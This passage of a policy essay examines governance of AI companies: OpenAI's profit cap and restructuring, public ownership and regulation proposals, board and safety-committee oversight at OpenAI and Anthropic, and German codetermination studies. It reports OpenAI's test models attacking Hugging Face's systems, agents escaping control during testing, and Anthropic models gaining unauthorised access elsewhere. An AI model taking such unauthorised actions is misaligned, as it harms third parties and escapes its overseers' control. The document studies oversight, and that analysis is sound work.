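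Fried and Reiter emphasise that both companies with fully protected guardians had a public crisis. That is a reason to worry, but two cases are too few to show how common failure would be. If only one in four such companies ever had a crisis, two chosen at random would both have one about 6% of the time. If half did, the figure would be 25%. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also went a combined total of about 25 years before their crises, and someone worried about dangerous AI might accept a crisis every dozen years or so if guardians prevented serious harm in the meantime.

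It is hard to observe whether guardians would prevent bad plans. A crisis produces lawsuits and newspaper articles, while a manager who drops a bad plan because the board would object may leave no record. The Waterbury factory is a rare exception, but only one side has told that story. Any count based on public events will therefore make guardians look worse than they are.

Fried and Reiter are confident that the override makes a crisis at Anthropic much less likely, but they admit that they don't know why Anthropic has avoided one so far. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years. But 15 years without a crisis could mean either that the override had kept sensible trustees from going too far or that the trustees had never opposed anything important. Outsiders could tell which was true only if Anthropic or the trust published what the trustees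 had asked for and how the company responded.

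## The case for removing the interest or regulating from outside

Some critics argue over whether guardians need more or less power. Others think it is a mistake to leave a company full of people who want a release and then ask a few others to block it.

The best argument for removing the interest is that a counterbalancing board has to succeed repeatedly, because investors and staff will want each release as much as the last. Even an excellent board, with a 90% chance of stopping any one dangerous model, has only about a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row. If nobody gained from releases, the company would probably propose fewer dangerous ones.

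These critics make two claims. The first is that society should remove the private stake, so that nobody gets rich by releasing the hospital model. The second is that society should take the decision away from the company, so that a chief executive who might gain billions would still need somebody else's permission. One can accept either claim without the other, because a nonprofit can decide on its own releases and a government can license a company with ordinary investors.

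### How OpenAI's profit cap worked

OpenAI began by removing the financial stake completely. Its nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, states that it "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicates its property to its charitable purposes. The difficulty with this approach was paying for computers. GPT-3 (2020) needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018), according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025).

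In March 2019 the organisation tried a compromise. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could earn only a limited return and the nonprofit would own everything above the limit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. At that multiple, an investor who put in $1 billion could receive up to $100 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $150 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $50 billion.

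Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft's $1 billion investment that July was not part of the first round. OpenAI negotiated later investors' caps separately and expected them to be lower. The Harvard chapter's estimate that Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion uses the first-round multiple, so it is probably much too high. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, notes that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. A cap of nine times would have limited the return on $1 billion to $9 billion. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap would double in about four years.

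A cap on returns changes what investors want only when they are close to it. Suppose a first-round investor put in $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and a risky release is equally likely to quadruple the value of his stake or wipe it out. If the stake is already worth $80 billion, the release would leave him with $160 billion on average without the cap but only $50 billion with it, so the cap makes him oppose the release. If the stake is worth $2 billion, he would have $4 billion on average either way, so he favours the release. OpenAI's cap of 100 times therefore did little to restrain investors while the company was small.

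### What the nonprofit got for giving up the cap

In its 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said that its structure did not offer investors or employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". It said many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and the rest had made their investment conditional on changes to the structure. OpenAI was defending its plans to a regulator, but the debt condition in its 2024 funding round supports its account.

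When OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, the nonprofit received 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion. At that valuation, anyone who had invested when the company was worth less than $5 billion could have made 100 times their money, ignoring dilution by later shares. OpenAI therefore removed the cap at about the time it might have begun to limit the earliest investors' returns.

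Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares what the nonprofit held before with what it received in exchange. It had owned about 2% of the equity, according to a 2023 report, and was entitled to all profits above the caps. In exchange, it received its 26% stake and a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

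Outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not published the caps either. Suppose the caps allowed investors and staff a total of $1 trillion, an invented figure. The nonprofit's claim on the excess would have paid nothing until OpenAI had returned that much, and would have overtaken a 26% stake at about $1.35 trillion. If OpenAI eventually returned $10 trillion, the old claim would have been worth $9 trillion, and the new stake would be worth $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. The nonprofit gave up most of the benefit of an extreme success for a large and more certain sum.

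David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Schizer said OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that a lawyer for Microsoft valued the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money.

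Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees and legal advocates, objects to OpenAI's new structure as well as the price. It called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". OpenAI's directors may still consider profit on matters other than safety and security, such as what to lobby for. The new structure also dropped OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence OpenAI built. The coalition sees another weakness in the company's certificate of incorporation, which lets two-thirds of shareholders remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the coalition's statement, told 80,000 Hours that the outcome was "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

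The coalition also worries that the warrant could make the nonprofit favour speed over caution. The shares would have to gain roughly 17% a year for 15 years to trigger it, and a safety committee that halted several models might make that less likely. This is a good objection, but the old arrangement had a similar flaw, because the nonprofit's claim on excess profits was worthless unless OpenAI became extremely profitable.

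### A public owner

A government could also share the profit with everyone instead of limiting it. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. Cappelletti (2026), in *AP Exclusive*, reports that an independent commission would oversee the resulting fund, which Sanders expects to be worth nearly $7 trillion. The fund would make direct payments to Americans and help pay for health care, education and housing. According to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*, the government would also have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board so that it could block harmful decisions.

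The previous section's example of a dangerous release, which left private shareholders $3 billion ahead, shows why public ownership might work. A public that owned half the company would receive $1.5 billion of that gain but also suffer the $8 billion of expected damage that the company never paid for, leaving it $6.5 billion worse off. Unlike the private shareholders, it would have a good reason to halt the release.

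But officials would vote the shares, and they might not weigh both sides. A fund of $7 trillion comes to about $20,000 for every American, and voters would notice a smaller payment sooner than an attack that was prevented. The companies may see some advantage in public ownership, because people who receive a share of AI profits have a reason to want AI companies to earn more. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* notes that OpenAI had itself proposed a public wealth fund. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*, Altman told Sanders privately that he also wanted the public to have equity, though not as much as 50%.

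Governments also want things other than dividends, such as military power or an advantage before an election. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that Sanders's plan would give the state dangerous control over a vital industry, and that taking the stock would violate the Fifth Amendment's protection of property. A smaller stake would reduce the danger of state control. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, generally may not own more than 10% of a listed company. But a 10% stake would give the public only some of the money and very little control.

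A publicly funded laboratory, such as those Yoshua Bengio proposes, would avoid taking anyone's property, but it would have to compete for staff and computers. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that a government-run project could employ foreign nationals, who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading laboratories. He also doubts that taxpayers would agree to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Even a successful public laboratory would leave OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors with the same interests, unless the government also bought or closed those companies.

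### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and both left the board after he returned. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), they wrote that they had joined hoping OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for responsible development. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that OpenAI, with a charitable mission and a nonprofit board in charge, had the best chance of governing itself, and that because even it had failed, governments needed to start building effective regulation immediately.

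The argument depends on OpenAI being the best case, and a supporter of balancing could say that its board was badly designed. Whether profit caused the failure is also disputed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, replied in The Economist that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

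Toner and McCauley have since said more about secrecy than about profit. In a 2024 TED talk, Toner called for outside auditors so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", OODA Loop reports. She testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In a deposition played at the same trial, McCauley said that OpenAI's structure could resist investors only if its leaders kept the board informed. She also said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

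This testimony gives some support to fixing the board, because a company could give its directors their own access to models and staff. A regulator would also depend on what the company told it, but it could fine the company for lying. OpenAI's directors could do little except dismiss the chief executive, and the staff reversed the dismissal within days.

Regardless of what went wrong at OpenAI, regulation has another advantage: a law could impose the same delay on every company, while a board can stop only its own. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that even if every company wanted to slow down, none would want to go first, because the first would lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI has said in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

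### Ambition without profit

Supporters of balancing reply that people want more than money from an AI company. While OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, Musk and Altman argued over who would run it. Altman testified that Musk wanted control as well as profit, and wanted that control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). California Insider reports that two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

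Neither piece of evidence completely isolates ambition from other motives, because the founders were also negotiating over a possible for-profit company, and Altman was testifying against Musk, who was suing him. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. OpenAI's charter is better evidence, because it says that the organisation must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AI's impact on society. A nonprofit whose staff believe this has a reason to race even if none of them own shares.

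As a remedy, the charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter, but Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation and so doesn't legally bind the company.

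Still, removing profit would weaken ambition even if it didn't end it. A founder who wants to be first needs billions of dollars and hundreds of engineers, and both are much harder to get without offering shares. OpenAI turned to investors for this reason, so a country that removed profit from its own laboratories might come to depend on another country's.

### Slow laws and improvised ones

The philosophers Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas share Toner and McCauley's distrust of appointed boards but not their confidence in the state. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, they refer to the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and put more hope in making corporate governance better represent humanity's interests.

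American politics gives them some support. The Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026, but an AI safety bill would normally need 60 Senate votes to pass. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

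Governments can act faster when they don't wait for a law. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its hacking-capable model Mythos, although the White House had no specific authority to block a release. By the summer, Ball was complaining in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government had created a de facto licensing system. He wrote that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that few of those officials had experience with advanced AI.

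That kind of control would probably stop the hospital model, but it might also stop a harmless one. An official could also approve a dangerous model because he liked the company. A law could set out who decides and on what grounds without describing the technology in detail, so it would go out of date more slowly.

### Where the positions overlap

In practice, most supporters of balancing already accept some removal. Anthropic's ban on trustees having a financial stake removes the interest from the overseers but not from the company. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2019 partnership, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Such rules disrupt a company far less than replacing its investors would, because it can still raise money and pay engineers in shares. Extending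 them to the chief executive would be harder, as a company might struggle to recruit one on those terms.

Outside regulation can also work through the board. Teodora Groza, in Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), argues that rules about finished products come too late, because companies decide what to research and how much risk to accept long before a release. She adds that voluntary safeguards give way under commercial pressure. She suggests the law could require independent safety boards inside AI companies, place a regulator's observers there, or give public authorities a "golden share", which carries a direct say in certain decisions.

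Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Speaking only for himself, he called for shared safety standards and international coordination in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He can vote to halt an OpenAI model but has no power over a rival's, so he has good reason to want outside checks as well as the board's.

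## Have the overseers used their powers, and did their decisions hold?

Paul Christiano's vote on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) matters only if the committee uses its powers and OpenAI's managers comply. OpenAI's overseers have openly defied a chief executive only once, in November 2023, before the committee existed. They have since worked mostly in private, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

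### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. The only reason it gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (quoted in Stokel-Walker). The board had six members, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman. The other four voted Altman out: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

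The four directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's consent. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back, but they refused and on Sunday night hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

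Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The old directors won some concessions, as Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats and the new board commissioned an outside investigation. Altman regained his seat the following March.

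The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four people who accused him of dishonesty without giving an example. The employees' shares also gave them a reason to side with him. Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat to leave believable, since 700 people no longer had to look for work separately.

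The directors' reasons for acting are still disputed. The investigation by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary, and the two directors who supervised the investigation had joined the board under the deal that reinstated Altman.

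In *Musk v. Altman*, Toner and McCauley described the same breakdown from the directors' side, testifying about learning of ChatGPT's launch from social media and doubting Altman's word. In an October 2025 deposition for the case, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of repeated lying. All three had their own conduct to defend, but their testimony is compatible with the investigation's finding. Even if the directors did not disagree with Altman about the danger of any particular product, they may have concluded that they could not oversee safety because they depended on him to tell them what the company was doing. If he had not told them about a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, they would not have known to intervene.

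Sutskever also said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The board began 2023 with nine members, but three left that year and nobody replaced them. Four votes were a majority of the remaining six, but would not have been a majority of nine. The directors' power to dismiss their chief executive therefore depended partly on which seats were empty.

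### Two formal delays

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September it removed him and gave the committee authority to delay releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. Nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, he said. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony from the trial transcript.

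This is the best public evidence that an overseer at either company has delayed a model and that the decision held. The source is the overseer himself, who testified in a trial where OpenAI benefited from looking well governed, but he was under oath.

Kolter's account does not show how the managers would behave in a serious dispute. He did not say how long his two delays lasted, and managers who accept every short delay could still fight a long one. If a new model would earn $4 billion a year (an invented figure), a week's delay would cost about $77 million, which a company that often misses its own launch dates by a week might not mind. A three-month delay would cost $1 billion. The word "requested" may be a polite way to describe an order, or it may mean that the committee, which can order a halt, has never had to.

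Some delays followed questions, and asking a question takes much less firmness than using the veto that Madison distrusted. If managers wait for the committee's final review before they release a model, a member who is uneasy about the hospital model can ask for another round of tests without accusing anybody of recklessness. The managers also have a reason to answer quickly and fully, because the launch is delayed until they do. But questions help only with dangers that the committee already suspects.

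OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, or why. Some of the delays may predate the October 2025 agreements, in which case the committee imposed them before it had the attorneys general's backing. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee its right of approval and the nonprofit board's written resolution on the committee's scope. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The coalition asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

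### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee therefore had some part in the response, but OpenAI has not explained what its oversight involved or whether it changed anything in the technical report that followed in August.

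The committee's part in the earlier decisions is unknown. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a related failure on 4 July, the company made a repair and resumed such evaluations three days later. The attack came the following weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Even before they knew of the attack, managers could have told the committee about the June warnings, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether they did.

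The committee has express power to halt only releases, and these models did their damage before any release. If the hospital model had behaved like this, it could have harmed patients while the committee was still waiting for the papers for its final review. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever tried to stop an internal test.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. His office had negotiated the agreement that left the nonprofit in control. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, prioritised growth over safety, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. According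 to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint's introduction treats the Foundation and the company as one and does not identify anything the Foundation's directors did or failed to do. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, not on the Foundation's duties as a charity. Still, if a court can fine the Foundation for what the company does in its test environment, the directors have a financial reason to find out what happens there.

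### The pauses and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed down twice after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the attack and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Ten days later OpenAI restarted its largest training run. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and late that month it said it would delay its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Toner, who had lost her board seat in 2023, called this "a good decision on their part" in an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

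It is unknown whether the SSC ordered any of this, recommended it, or heard about it afterwards. Not For Private Gain, written after the August pause, still listed the committee's use of its powers among the things OpenAI should disclose. The restart on 28 August was as much a safety decision as the pause, and the committee's part in it is also unclear.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, comes closest to explaining who made the later decisions. It confirms that OpenAI was pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It adds that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC, but it does not identify who made the September decisions. Later in November, Altman and Brockman signed an essay that, according to Free Press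 Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, described the September pause as coming at "a real competitive cost".

The simplest reading is that managers made these decisions themselves, and they had private reasons to. OpenAI was planning a public offering, California was investigating it, and a second attack on another company could have harmed OpenAI more than losing a few weeks of training. A company that wants to grow can have reason to pause when the harm is public and somebody is likely to sue. That incentive would not help much with the hospital model if nobody could trace an attack on a hospital back to the company that built the model.

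But the committee may have influenced the managers without giving an order. Managers who expect it to refuse a release have little reason to ask, so an overseer with a reputation for refusing would leave a record like this one. The committee's minutes could settle the question by showing whether its members raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the managers decided to delay it. The only evidence that Christiano contributed to the delay is that he joined the committee on 9 September, less than three weeks before the announcement.

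### Who does the committee's work?

The SSC consisted of part-time directors, and a committee that meets occasionally needs other people to read test results for it. In its September assessment, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it had announced were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

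Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for the company to do the safety research, since it has the researchers. But someone at the nonprofit has to be able to judge whether that research is good enough, and Taylor indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research.

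The committee could look for Madison's allies among the company's safety staff, but there may be fewer of them now. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an anonymous campaign page, claims that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, most recently Preparedness, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have moved their staff to other teams. Even so, a committee member who used to call the head of a safety team would now have to work out whom to ask.

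The September assessment also criticised the overlap between the two boards, because Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not sit on both. In July OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that buy OpenAI's services on a large scale, and OpenAI advertises this.

Christiano's appointment has since given the OpenAI Foundation the second separate director that the attorneys general required. The Foundation announced that he would observe the company's board without a vote. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven Foundation directors, so nine still serve on both boards. To defend a halt against the company's wishes, the two separate directors would need the votes of at least four of those nine.

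Some of the nine have interests of their own. According to the same page, D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, as do Altman and Brockman. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. A director who owns part of a chip supplier gains when OpenAI needs more chips, even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

Christiano has an unusually strong motive to act. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI: about 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. Someone who believes those numbers thinks that he and most other people could die, which is a better reason to resist a release than the respect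 of his colleagues. He could still be outvoted, or decide that a cautious OpenAI in the lead was the least bad option.

Christiano's arrival on OpenAI's committee also means that the US government can no longer use his expertise to evaluate models. He advises its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI.

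Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour outsiders can verify. California then quoted his sentence about the risk of losing control, without naming him, in its complaint against the foundation he helps to direct. Other directors may decide it is safer to say nothing in public, which would be a pity because statements like his are one of the few ways to learn what overseers think.

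### Late rules and a missing report

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, are supposed to guide both managers and the SSC. OpenAI promised in the framework to review the rules at least once a year, but as of September it had not updated them since April 2025. They were so old that they did not mention that the SSC belonged to the nonprofit or could halt a release.

The rules also did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model got there. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was therefore improvising Astra's safeguards, but credited the company for promising in August to update the rules.

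An out-of-date rulebook makes an overseer's job harder. If the rules had required a particular kind of monitoring for a Critical model, a committee member could have checked whether it was in place. Without such a rule, she has to decide without staff what would be adequate, while the people who designed the safeguards assure her they are good.

OpenAI's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use it to explain what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack and how often the SSC had used its authority. No such report seems to have appeared by December. OpenAI may be counting the year differently, or it may have sent something to the attorneys general without publishing it, although the agreements call for a public report.

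### Anthropic's quieter record

Anthropic published a report on its public benefit in October. Davis, who took the title of *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* from the first of the report's five aims, says the report is 20 pages long. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote the foreword, and Davis describes her as the chair of the company's board. OpenAI's chairman, by contrast, does not work for the company.

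The most important known test of Anthropic's overseers came in February 2026, when the company dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve any changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed its own rule, both bodies knew of the change in advance and neither prevented it. No director or trustee is publicly known to have objected, and the trustees' advice is not publicly known.

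The trustees may have agreed with the managers. A conscientious trustee could accept the argument that a company that stops alone could leave the field to less careful rivals. But the policy change weakened the trustees' position. Under the old policy, a trustee who wanted to stop the hospital model could ask the managers to keep a promise. Now she would have to persuade them that a pause was wise, and they could answer that a competitor was only two months behind.

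The trust was also poorly placed to resist the change, because its directors did not become a majority of the board until April, two months later. Jay Kreps's resignation ended that majority in May, and the trust then went more than four months without restoring it. Nobody could have stopped the trust from filling the seat, though good directors may be hard to recruit for a company about to go public.

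Not For Private Gain notes that during those months Anthropic's models, like Meta's, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. It is not known whether Anthropic's trustees asked for an explanation or its directors demanded changes, and there is no publicly known case of either body overruling Anthropic's management. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to publish very much. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the trust has privately prevented several mistakes or has never disagreed with anyone.

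### The cases and the four conditions

The table scores each case on information, motive, authority and the ability to make a decision hold. Overseers clearly faced organised resistance only in 2023, and they lost. One defeat is weak evidence about the next dispute, because even if overseers won half of all such disputes, they would lose the first one half the time. Today's directors also have a clearer legal duty and the attorneys general to support them, but they have no new way to stop engineers from leaving.

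| Case | Information | Motive | Authority | Did the decision hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Partial: the directors distrusted what he told them and misjudged the staff | Yes | Yes | No: he returned within days |
| The SSC's two formal delays, dates undisclosed | Enough to ask for a delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody opposed them |
| OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack, June and July 2026 | Unknown whether anyone warned the SSC | Unknown | Doubtful: its express power to halt covers releases | No SSC decision is known |
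| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Doubtful, for the same reason | The pauses took effect, but the SSC's part is unknown |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | OpenAI was still holding it back in mid-November, but the SSC's part is unknown |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Probably, if Anthropic consulted the board and trust | No sign of any objection | The board could refuse; the trust could advise but had not yet elected a majority | No attempt to stop the change is known |

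## Do seats for other interests change what a company does?

As of December 2026, no director at OpenAI or Anthropic represents hospitals or anyone else a model might harm, and no leading American AI company reserves board seats for such groups. Several people have proposed multi-stakeholder boards for AI companies, but evidence on how such boards behave has to come from other industries.

### What happened when Germany dropped worker directors

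A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the company. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and usually approves the largest investments. In many companies, workers elect some of the supervisory board's members, which is called codetermination. Its effects are hard to measure because the law mostly requires it at large companies, which differ from small ones in many other ways.

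Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, avoided this problem by using a change in German law. Until 1994, German stock corporations of any size, except small family-owned ones, had to give workers at least a third of the seats. A last-minute political compromise abolished the rule for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they grew past 500 employees, but kept it permanently for older ones. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different kinds of board while they stayed small.

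The economists compared corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, in case companies founded in 1993 differed from those founded in 1995 for some other reason.

Worker directors made little difference to pay. Estimates of the increase ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the economists could rule out an increase above about 4%. Pay was no more equal within the companies, and workers did not receive a larger share of what their companies produced.

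The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that codetermination would reduce investment, because workers would start "eating up" a company they had power over and investors would refuse to fund it. People have a similar worry about AI companies with strict guardians. But the German companies with worker directors had roughly 55% to 80% more buildings, machines, patents and other fixed assets per worker. These estimates are very imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or more than double. They are better evidence that investment did not collapse than that it rose by any particular amount.

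The results on outsourcing were less stable. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) first reported that companies with worker directors did more of their work themselves. These companies produced about 16 percentage points more of their sales value in-house than other companies, where the share was 43%. In the later version of the paper, which used a smaller sample over a shorter period, the effect was close to zero.

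Most of the companies had fewer than 500 employees, and the worker directors were always in the minority. Most supervisory board votes are reportedly unanimous. That could mean worker directors win concessions before the vote, or that they go along with what the shareholders' directors want.

Studies of other countries have found similarly small effects. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to board representation. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) found at most small improvements in wages and job security, and slightly higher productivity. Interviews for the paper suggested that the seats helped people share information but gave workers little extra power.

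France began requiring worker directors in 2013. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that these directors had limited access to board committees and no significant effect on company performance. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report that research on large French companies after 2015 reached results similar to their own, even though French industrial relations are much more hostile. They also describe a comparison of ten major reforms across Europe that found no significant effect on wages or economic growth.

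The French committees matter for AI companies because a full board may see a decision only after a committee has settled it. If hospitals elected a director at OpenAI but she did not sit on the Safety and Security Committee, she might learn of the hospital model's release only after the committee had approved it.

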